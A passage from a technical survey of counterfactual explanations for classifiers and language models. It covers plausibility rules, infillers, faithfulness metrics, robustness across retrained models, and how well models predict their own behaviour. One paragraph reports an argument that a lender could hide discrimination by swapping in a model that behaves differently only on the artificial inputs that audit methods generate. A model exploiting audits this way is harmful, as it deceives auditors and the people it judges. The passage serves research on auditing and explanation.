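| a surgeon who transplants kidneys | 40% | 300 |

With a threshold of 0.30, replacing the work alone is enough, since it shifts the share of letters by 0.50. If a plausibility rule also requires each pairing to occur at least ten times, the nurse who transplants kidneys is excluded, and the closest allowed edit changes both the job and the work. A reader who sees this edit will attribute the shift to the job as well, although the job has no effect on the model's output.

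The explanation is valid because changing both fragments does produce the shift, but it doesn't follow that both changes were needed. Irreducibility would normally justify that inference, but this edit is irreducible only among the prompts that the rule allows. If the pruning step could run the forbidden prompt, it would restore "nurse", find that the shift was still 0.50, and discard the change of job. It therefore makes sense to apply a plausibility rule when choosing which prompt to show people, but not when testing which changes mattered. They could then be told that the change of work caused the shift and that the new job is only there to make the example realistic.

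The two-part edit is the better answer for some purposes. Like the biologist with the correlated genes, a hospital manager who wants to predict which staff will get letters about kindness can use job titles, because in practice the people who transplant kidneys are surgeons.

A distance can have the same effect as a rule. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, show that with the usual squared distance, all the likely counterfactuals for a linear model can lie where the data have almost no probability. They propose to treat the original input and its counterfactual as a pair drawn together from the data. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of $\rho$, the model uses only B, and a person who is average on both needs B to rise by one standard deviation. The smallest change under the squared distance and the most probable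 change under their approach are

$$(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = (0, 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = (\rho, 1).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, A rises by 0.8 standard deviations even though the model never uses A. If A is savings and B is income, the result is a realistic picture of a richer applicant, but the applicant can't learn from it that savings don't affect the lender's decision.

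### Many valid edits and one explanation

The general argument that explanations partly describe the data goes as follows:

1. Whether an edit is valid is a fact about the model, because checking it means running the model.
2. One output usually has many valid edits, and a search reports only one or a few of them.
3. A distance, a fragment size and an infiller determine which edit the search reports, and all three come from outside the model.
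4. Infillers, and some distances, are products of human text.
5. Therefore the choice of edit partly reflects human text, even when the edit is valid.

One can object that a counterfactual's validity is weak evidence about the model if the changed input is odd enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a model has not been trained on such inputs, so its behaviour on them is extrapolation. The behaviour is still real. Anyone who asks for a letter about a nurse who transplants kidneys will get one, and people who attack models look for odd inputs on purpose. But the behaviour may be a poor guide to what the model does with ordinary prompts.

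Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently.) They hold that an explanation should change when the model uses a different internal mechanism, but should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. One of their reasons is that a lender could fraudulently hide discrimination by replacing its model with one that makes the same decisions about real applicants but does not discriminate on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate.

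AXE, their own test of explanations, uses no artificial inputs. It checks how well the model's prediction for one person can be recovered from its predictions for the people most similar on the features that the explanation names as important. In their experiments it detected every such deception. However, if job title and work always went together in real prompts, AXE could not show which one mattered in the case of the nurse, because both would predict the letters equally well. Only an odd prompt could separate them, so an auditor who needs to know whether the job title itself matters must run odd prompts. Someone forecasting everyday behaviour should give those prompts little weight.

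Restricting a search to realistic inputs doesn't guarantee a representative explanation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that a realistic change to a picture can still flip a classifier's label because of a local irregularity that isn't typical of the classifier's behavior elsewhere.

One output can have many valid edits. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a picture that a classifier labels 7. The classifier gave all three pictures the new label with high probability, but one was almost indistinguishable from the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one looked like a 7. Text allows even more valid edits. If just one in a hundred of the 43,500 two-word changes to a 30-word prompt is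 valid, there are 435 valid explanations.

Requiring a minimal edit narrows the choice, but which edit is minimal can depend on the distance measure. Reporting many valid edits is a better remedy. If all 435 change Maria's work and only half change her job, that pattern reveals more about the model than any single edit does, though it still depends on which candidates the infiller proposed.

Not every outside influence changes what an explanation describes. A ruler is external to the object it measures, but a length in inches still describes the object. Counting changed words is a similar convention and contains no information about nurses or surgeons. An infiller, however, supplies content. When it fills the gap in "a nurse who ____", it mostly proposes things that nurses do. Suppose it proposes "transplants kidneys" once in 1,000 attempts after "nurse" and once in 20 after "surgeon". With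 ten fillings for each version, the search has a 1 percent chance of trying "a nurse who transplants kidneys" and a 40 percent chance of trying "a surgeon who transplants kidneys". The infiller therefore has much the same effect as a plausibility rule, even though nobody wrote one.

### Typos that disappear in rewriting

Infillers and rewriters also make unrequested changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. To measure how much an attribute of a text affects its score, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts, changing only that attribute. But GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well.

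One experiment demonstrated the resulting bias by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reviews were then rewritten to change whether they began with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on the score. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos caused the difference.

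Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again but still had no typos. It also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as typos increased. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect.

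Reber and colleagues measure average effects, which they distinguish from finding the smallest change to one input, but the same precaution would work for a counterfactual explanation. An infiller could change "nurse" to "surgeon" and then back to "nurse", and the test would compare the surgeon prompt with the restored nurse prompt instead of the original. If the original and restored prompts produce different letters, the infiller has altered something else that matters.

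### Separate measures for faithfulness and plausibility

The three versions of the 7 were all valid, so validity could not determine which of them best described the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two further properties. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have been drawn from the real data for the target class $y^+$, and faithful if it could have been drawn from what the model has learned about that class:

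$$\text{plausible: } x' \sim p(x \mid y^+) \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is a narrower idea of faithfulness than describing how the model behaves in general.

We can construct a distribution over pictures from a classifier's scores, even though the classifier doesn't output one itself. The energy $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ is the classifier's raw score for the target class with the sign reversed, so if the target is 7, a picture that scores highly as a 7 has low energy. A sampler starts from a random picture and moves step by step towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to the sampler's pictures, and implausibility is its average distance to real pictures of the target class.

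Their method, ECCCo, looks for a counterfactual by minimising

$$L(x', y^+) + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first term penalises missing the target label and the second penalises distance, as in the method of Wachter and colleagues. The third favours low energy. The last penalises inputs that leave the classifier uncertain, by estimating how many labels remain credible given its errors on held-out data. None of these terms requires a separate model of the data. In the nurse example, a model that responds only to her work gives both job titles the same score, so changing the title doesn't lower the energy, and the distance term keeps the original title.

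REVISE, the main alternative, searches within the compressed representation of a separate generative model trained on the data. Its counterfactuals look realistic, but they depend on that second model as well as on the one being explained. The table compares the methods on California housing data, for ordinary neural networks and for joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic inputs. Lower values are better throughout.

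| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo produces the most faithful counterfactuals and the least plausible ones. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this as correct, because such networks have not learned what realistic inputs look like. REVISE produces far more plausible counterfactuals for the same networks, which could give a user too favourable an impression of the networks. For the joint energy models, faithfulness and plausibility coincide, and REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo.

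ECCCo's gain in faithfulness is modest. For the ordinary networks, it reduces unfaithfulness by 9 percent compared with the method of Wachter and colleagues, and on handwritten digits the unfaithfulness scores are 0.243 and 0.247 respectively. ECCCo also has an advantage on this metric because it minimises the same energy that is used to generate the metric's samples. The results for REVISE are more persuasive because REVISE does not use the energy, yet its counterfactuals became about as faithful as ECCCo's once the networks had learned realistic inputs.

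In later work on counterfactual training, Altmeyer and colleagues sought plausibility through the model instead of the explanation method, by penalising the model during training when its counterfactuals differed from real examples of the target class. By one measure, this made counterfactuals about 10 percent less implausible on three of four real tabular datasets, with no significant difference on the fourth. The training worked best with counterfactuals from ECCCo. They had not expected a model to learn much from REVISE's counterfactuals, because those depend largely on the quality of a separate generative model. This is indirect evidence that a realistic counterfactual can contain more information about the tool that produced it than about the model it is supposed to explain.

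### When the model judges its own explanations

A distribution over inputs has to be reconstructed from a classifier's scores, but an autoregressive language model defines one directly, because the chain rule gives a probability for any prompt as well as any response. One could therefore judge a changed prompt's plausibility by the probability the explained model assigns to it.

This test is a reasonable measure of faithfulness in the sense of Altmeyer and colleagues, but it is circular as a measure of plausibility. A language model is an estimate of what people write, and the test would use that estimate to measure whether the explanation resembles what people write. If the estimate is wrong, the test will be wrong in the same way.

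Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of the surgeons in real requests for letters are women, but the model gives requests about female surgeons a combined share of only 5 percent. A rule that excludes anything below 10 percent would then remove every prompt about a female surgeon. If the model also writes worse letters for these women, the search would miss this, and the same underestimate may have caused both the worse letters and the removal of the prompts that would reveal them.

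The model's own probabilities are still useful for studying the model. Chatzi and colleagues want their regenerated texts to be consistent with the explained model's picture of the world, and they use the texts to look for biases in it. This is a problem only when someone treats the texts as evidence of what is realistic.

Using a different language model as the judge removes the strict circularity, but language models and infillers that learned from much the same text are likely to share some mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that generative models used to keep altered inputs realistic need validation of their own, and the same applies to the judge. A collection of real user prompts is a safer standard, but almost every long prompt in it will be unique, so in practice one can only check whether parts of a changed prompt occur together, as in the table of jobs and work.

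If a language model's probabilities matched human text perfectly, an explanation of them would describe the model and the data equally well. The distinction matters where the model differs from the data, which is also where its probabilities are least reliable for judging whether a text is plausible.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

One can test what an explanation depends on by replacing one component and repeating the search. The infiller is the easiest component to replace. If the search edits the same fragments with another infiller, the choice of fragments is unlikely to be an artefact of the first. If the fragments change, but repeated searches with the same infiller agree with each other, then the infiller influenced the choice. The infiller can also affect the size of an edit, as it did with MiCE.

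The kind of replacement matters too. In an experiment from *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), a language model had to identify which of two statements was illogical. Adding random noise to the representation of the input gave the two answers similar probabilities, which suggests only that the noise had damaged the model's understanding. Replacing tokens so that the other statement became the correct answer swapped the probabilities, as it should.

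One can also keep the search tools and replace the model being explained. PCE-1 gave different explanations for Llama and OLMo from the same headline, so the prompt and method alone can't have determined them, though sampling noise may account for part of the difference. Identical explanations would be harder to interpret, because the two models may have learned the same pattern or the tools may have produced the same edit regardless of the model. Under the plausibility rule, a model that responds only to Maria's work gets the same explanation as one that responds only when her job and her work both change. A simple program that only counts the word "comforts" is a useful control. The search is at fault if it attributes this program's output to the job title.

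A more demanding comparison retrains the same kind of model from a different random start. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) does this for classifiers of tabular data. It computes counterfactuals for one model and records how often they remain valid for five others, each trained separately. On a spam dataset, an older method's counterfactuals were valid 99 percent of the time for the original model and 77 percent for the others. On breast cancer data, the figures were 100 and 66 percent. Many of the older method's counterfactuals therefore depended on details of one training run.

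AVCG trains a generator to produce counterfactuals that are valid, on average, for many variants of the model. One version makes the variants by randomly switching off parts of the network, and another keeps only variants that are nearly as accurate as the best. AVCG's counterfactuals were valid for at least 99.6 percent of the separately trained models on all four datasets.

Duell and colleagues also give a bound. If the probability $f(x')$ of the target label has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the variants, then for a new model drawn from the same set,

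$$P\big(f_{\text{new}}(x') > m - \beta\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

With a mean of 0.95, a variance of 0.002 and $\beta = 0.45$, the new model will give the target label a probability above 0.5 at least 99 percent of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover a model trained on different data or in a different way.

This stability is valuable to a loan applicant, because the lender may retrain its model before she applies again. It is less helpful to someone who wants to understand one particular model, because a counterfactual that works for every model trained on some data mostly describes what models learn from that data. AVCG's training objective discourages counterfactuals that work for only a single model, though these may reveal a quirk of that model. On the income dataset, AVCG's counterfactuals were all about equally far from the real data, whatever the starting point, as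 would be expected if the generator sent nearly everyone to the same typical case.

Training a large language model five times is too expensive for most researchers, but they can repeat only the last stage of training with different random starts, or train small models several times. If an edit works on all the versions, its effect is probably due to the shared data and training method.

### A comparison with word counts

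The easiest comparison replaces the model with a simple predictor built from word frequencies. One can run the same search on this predictor and see whether it finds the same edit. For example, changing "nurse" to "surgeon" in Maria's prompt lowered the model's log-probability of the word "kind" by 1.8 nats, a factor of about 6 in probability. Suppose that in a large collection of real letters, "kind" is four times as common in letters about nurses as in letters about surgeons. The simple predictor would then give a fall of log 4, or 1.39 nats. The remaining 0.41 nats mean that the model exaggerates the association in the letters by a factor of about 1.5.

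The 1.39 nats still describe the model's behaviour, since the model could have failed to learn the association. But anyone with the letters could have guessed the figure from word counts. An explanation that contains nothing beyond what those counts predict gives little reason to prefer this model to another, or to suspect that it has a fault that didn't come from the data.

*ExplainerPFN* suggests how much can be guessed this way. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained this system on artificial datasets to estimate Shapley values for tabular models that it can't query. It receives only the data and the predictions the model has already made. Its estimates were about as good as those of methods that had seen two to ten of the real explanations. They acknowledge that it can't recover what is specific to one model, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values,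 and they describe its output as true to the data. A method with full access to the model should therefore have to beat such a guess before anyone credits it with describing the model.

### Tracing an edit inside the model

All these comparisons rely on inputs and outputs, but Im and colleagues also look inside the model. In their study of ethical disputes, adding the suggestion that the author was in the wrong lowered accuracy more for the DeepSeek model (from 72.3 to 62.5 percent) than for the Gemma model.

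To find where in the network the suggestion takes effect, they trained a small additional network to adjust the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token) halfway through its layers. The adjustment was meant to make the model respond to a prompt with the suggestion as it would to the same prompt without it, and vice versa. They measured success by how much of the difference between the two sets of next-token distributions disappeared, which was 47.8 percent for DeepSeek. When they trained the additional network to reproduce the activations themselves, the figure was only 20.4 percent, and Gemma's outputs ended up further from the target than before, so similar activations did not guarantee similar behaviour.

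The adjustments that mattered most were often at tokens with little meaning. In Gemma, these included line breaks, indents, and words from the question "Is the author in the wrong?" But the additional network is a separate model, and what it learned might not describe the original. Im and colleagues therefore removed it and tested these positions directly with activation patching, which copies the activations there from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. Patching the question and the filler tokens removed 16.2 percent of the difference for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek, several times as much as patching the same number of random positions.

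The advantage of this method here is that it needs no infiller, distance or plausibility rule once someone has chosen the edit. The result depends on the explained model and on how the researchers measure it. In the nurse example, one could copy the activations at "surgeon" into the run about a nurse who comforts patients. If the letter stayed the same, this would be evidence that the change of job was unnecessary.

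The method does not help with choosing an edit. Im and colleagues chose the suggestion in advance, used the same sentence throughout, and studied only one kind of task. The positions they patched account for less than a fifth of the suggestion's effect, so most of its route through the network remains unknown. Patching also has a problem similar to the one with odd inputs, because combining activations from two prompts may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

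## Whether counterfactual explanations predict the model's behaviour

One test of a counterfactual explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do with other prompts. This test needs only inputs and outputs, whereas tracing an edit through a network requires access to its activations. Suppose that replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" in a prompt about Maria makes a model praise her skill before her kindness. A reader may infer that "anaesthetist" would have the same effect, and can check by running that prompt. If such inferences are usually wrong, the explanation is a poor guide to the model, even though the edit it reports is valid.

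Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which people who have read an explanation can correctly predict the model's outputs for related inputs. Goethals and colleagues came close to testing this when they used words from their explanations to pick new headlines, but most of the research concerns explanations that models write themselves.

### Eagles, penguins and pork belly

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. That prediction is correct if the model does answer "yes", even though penguins can't fly. GPT-4 failed a test of this kind. It answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly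 eat pork. But it also answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

Their main measure is precision. Let $C^*$ be the set of related inputs for which the explanation $e$ implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ the answer that a reader infers for input $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\big].$$

If an explanation implies an answer to six of ten related questions, and the reader predicts five of the six correctly, its precision is 5/6, or 0.83. The other four questions don't count, so an explanation could have high precision even if it applies to very few questions. A second measure, generality, guards against this. It is 1 minus the average similarity between the inputs in $C^*$, so it is higher for an explanation that applies to a wide variety of questions.

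Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, had a precision of about 80 percent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50. To test the measure, Chen and colleagues had models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. They also found that precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

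High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted the same answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without explanations. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, which was more accurate to begin with. In a smaller study of 50 questions, people also predicted better with explanations.

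The gains depended on how the researchers changed the questions. When they added background facts to a question, the stronger judge was right 62.7 percent of the time without any explanation, so it had less room to improve. The weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, probably because judges could decline to guess and the accuracy figure counts this as a failure. Some of the improvement may come from judges answering more often rather than predicting better.

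### Summaries and medical advice

An explanation can narrow down what a model's summary will contain, but it can't let a reader predict the summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small units, such as "the key event" or "a quotation". They look for related articles that contain all the units, and define precision as the share of units that appear in the model's summaries of those articles.

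Medical advice needs two kinds of unit, patient details and recommendations. The related question must mention all the patient details in the explanation, and precision is the share of the explanation's recommendations that appear in the model's answer to that question. The table gives precision for explanations the model wrote before its answer and for ones it wrote afterwards. People checked the first row, and GPT-4 Turbo checked the others.

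| Model | Summaries, explained before | Summaries, explained after | Medical advice, explained before | Medical advice, explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Generality was also higher for summaries (0.49 to 0.67) than for medical advice (0.19 to 0.26). Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarising, better than how they apply knowledge.

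The results for summaries are less impressive than they look. The models were instructed to keep these explanations abstract and avoid the article's topic, which favours generality. Nearly any summary of a news story includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. Unlike Hong and Roth's comparison, precision doesn't subtract what a reader would have guessed anyway.

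The medical results may be too pessimistic. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 percent of the medical explanations into units correctly, and only 52 of the 90 related questions it wrote contained all the necessary details. A related question can also include a new detail that ought to change the advice. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If he adds that he has just started taking a caffeine supplement, the model may reasonably tell him to stop taking it. The explanation for the first answer then predicts the second badly, even though it may have been accurate.

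### Models that write their own counterfactuals

One can ask a language model to explain its answer by writing a changed input, instead of searching for the edit. This changed input is called a self-generated counterfactual. For example, a model that predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man might write that it would have predicted the opposite if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, and anyone can check it by giving the model the changed input in a new conversation.

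Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. In one of their examples, a Llama model correctly calculates that a box of sweets weighs 16 pounds. Someone puts in 2 pounds of jelly beans, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the total with gummy worms. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model's own answer was 26. (Changing the 2 pounds to 3.5 would have made 25 the correct answer.)

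On a set of such maths problems, between 0 and 13 percent of the revised problems led to the target answer, depending on the model. When the earlier conversation was still in the model's context, the figures were 17 to 86 percent, probably because the context contained the target answer. A validity test therefore has to start a new conversation. The models did much better at changing the sentiment of short film reviews, with six of the seven models succeeding at least 84 percent of the time.

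Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often than larger ones, but in their own results the 70-billion-parameter Llama did so more often than the 8-billion one on all six datasets. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) also finds that larger models produce valid counterfactuals more often. It covers ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and two tasks: classifying film reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama's counterfactuals changed its own label for 3 percent of film reviews, and the largest Llama's did so for 82 percent. For Qwen, the figures were 17 and 94 percent.

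On average, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the rate. For Llama on film reviews, the gains had nearly stopped by 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model is about three doublings larger, but its rate was only 2.5 points higher.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt that had the model list the words responsible for its label and then change only those. The edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had highlighted, but they were no more likely to change the label. The extra step made the explanations look better to human readers but did not make them more accurate about the model.

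A model can achieve even a high success rate with little self-knowledge. Any competent writer can rewrite a negative review so that nearly every classifier labels it positive. One example in the study replaces "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" with "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The label changes, but the edit doesn't show which of the three complaints mattered, or whether replacing one would have been enough. Finding out requires knowing the closest counterfactual, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

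### Datasets small enough to search completely

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using datasets small enough to run the model on every possible input. The first has 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. The second has 1,600 houses, described by floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicts whether each costs more than $1.5 million. The third has 1,936 patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicts whether each has heart disease.

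The model made a prediction for each entry and then had to revise the entry so that its prediction would change. The researchers already had its prediction for every possible revision, so they could look up whether the revision worked and which working revision was closest to the original entry. The test didn't depend on whether the predictions were true of real people or houses.

They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each of the $p$ features by that feature's range and averages the results:

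$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Floor area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so adding 1,000 square feet to a house gives a distance of (1,000/9,500)/4, or 0.026. Suppose this is the smallest change that works, but the model also proposes two extra bedrooms. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so the extra two add (2/4)/4, or 0.125. The total distance is 0.151, and the excess distance beyond the closest counterfactual is 0.125.

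The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one condition, they could make any revision that would change their prediction. In the other, they had to make the smallest such revision, and the prompt included instructions for calculating the distance. The table gives the results for o3 and the average over all seven models. Excess distance covers only valid revisions.

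| Dataset | Model | Validity, any revision | Excess distance | Validity, smallest revision | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Income | Average | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| House prices | Average | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |
| Heart disease | Average | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

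When free to make any revision, o3 always succeeded but changed far more than necessary. Asked for a house that it would price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time. That house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On average, models found a closest counterfactual in only 2.9 percent of cases.

When asked for the smallest revision, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. The share of exact matches rose to 14.9 percent on average, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset. The excess distances in this condition are small partly because of selection, since a tiny revision works only if the original entry was already close to the point where the prediction changes.

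Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with three other distance measures to check whether the result depended on Gower's distance: the MAD-weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues, a squared distance, and one based on embeddings. Validity still fell from 100 percent to about 12 or 13 percent when the prompt asked for the smallest revision. The paper gives house prices as the dataset for this check, but its Gower figures match Llama's results on the income data. Twenty rewordings of the prompt and a higher temperature also made little difference.

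They then considered two possible reasons for the models' failures. Unstable predictions, which would leave no fixed boundary to find, don't seem to explain most of Llama's failures on the income question, since 91.4 percent of its failed revisions failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty comparing distances may have held back Gemma, Llama, Claude and GPT-4.1, which picked the closest of four houses only 58 to 72 percent of the time in a multiple-choice test. It can't explain the failures of o3, which was right every time, or of the DeepSeek models, which were right at least 98 percent of the time.

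The researchers found no explicit attempt by the larger DeepSeek model to predict its own answers in 30 of its reasoning traces. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as if someone else were setting the price. They then gave it a six-step plan that required it to propose revisions, predict its own answer to each, and adjust. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the predictions were often wrong. A person with access to the model would do better to run the revisions and read the answers.

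The study found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models performed much better. The two findings are compatible because much of the improvement with size comes from models smaller than those in the first study, and because changing the label of a review is easier than landing just past a numerical boundary.

The three studies used only classification tasks and maths problems, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. So the results don't show how well current models would do, or whether any model could name the smallest change to a prompt that would alter the content of a letter it wrote.

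### Renaming two parameters

Tests on small tables have known answers but don't closely resemble ordinary use. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations instead. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, and another language model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in various ways, samples 30 new responses to each version, and records how often the behaviour occurs. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

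A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma misstated the range in one of 30 responses. Gemma had evidently relied on the names, which suggest an upper and a lower limit.

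To turn such experiments into a test, Karvonen and colleagues write claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. They discard the edits in between because, with 30 responses per version, a measured change of 25 points could easily reflect a true change of 35. This gap makes the worst errors rare. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured change will be 50 points or more about once in 7,000 attempts. Errors are more likely in borderline cases. An edit that lowers the rate from 65 to 35 percent will show a measured change of 15 points or less about one time in nine.

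The edits in the Gemma example are informative but not minimal. Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate from about 87 percent to 17 percent, and renaming only "min" reduced it to about 7 percent. Either change alone passes the 50-point cut-off, so the edit that renames both isn't even irreducible. The larger edit was still worth testing, because the experiments are more informative together than individually. For instance, the error rate was 57 percent with the names "upper" and "lower", which supports the idea that names suggesting limits cause the error. A reader could use this to predict the error rate with "highest" and "lowest".

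### Reading activations and learning from measured edits

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features with short labels, natural-language autoencoders describe the activations in prose, and activation oracles answer questions about them. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true, using either one of the tools or the conversation alone. It couldn't run edited prompts, because that would have given it the answer.

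None of the tools helped. Each score below is the probability that a true claim about Gemma receives a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

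The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its descriptions also made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 percent and raised it on false claims from 74 to 81 percent.

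The researchers kept only claims with a concrete mechanism, a result that another agent could reproduce, and an edit that changed only one thing. For Gemma, filtering the claims this way and balancing true and false ones reduced their number from 4,433 to 1,294. The tools gave no benefit on the unfiltered claims either, so the filtering doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

Training on measured edits worked better. The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on conversations they had not seen, including ones from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8's score. They also improved at judging whether a hint in the prompt had determined their answer, a task the training did not cover. Before training, when the hint was the user's opinion on a moral dispute,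 the smaller model always answered that removing it would make a difference. After training, it gave this answer in 82 percent of the cases where the hint mattered and 9 percent of those where it didn't. The larger model still gave this answer too rarely, in only 11 percent of the cases where the hint mattered.

This improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. A Llama model trained on the same data about the small Qwen model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The training apparently taught both models patterns that an outside observer could learn.

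Predicting the effect of a proposed edit is easier than thinking of the edit. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the models confidently described edits that often didn't work. Mayne and others reported a more favourable result in 2026 for decisions about tabular data, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may be responsible.

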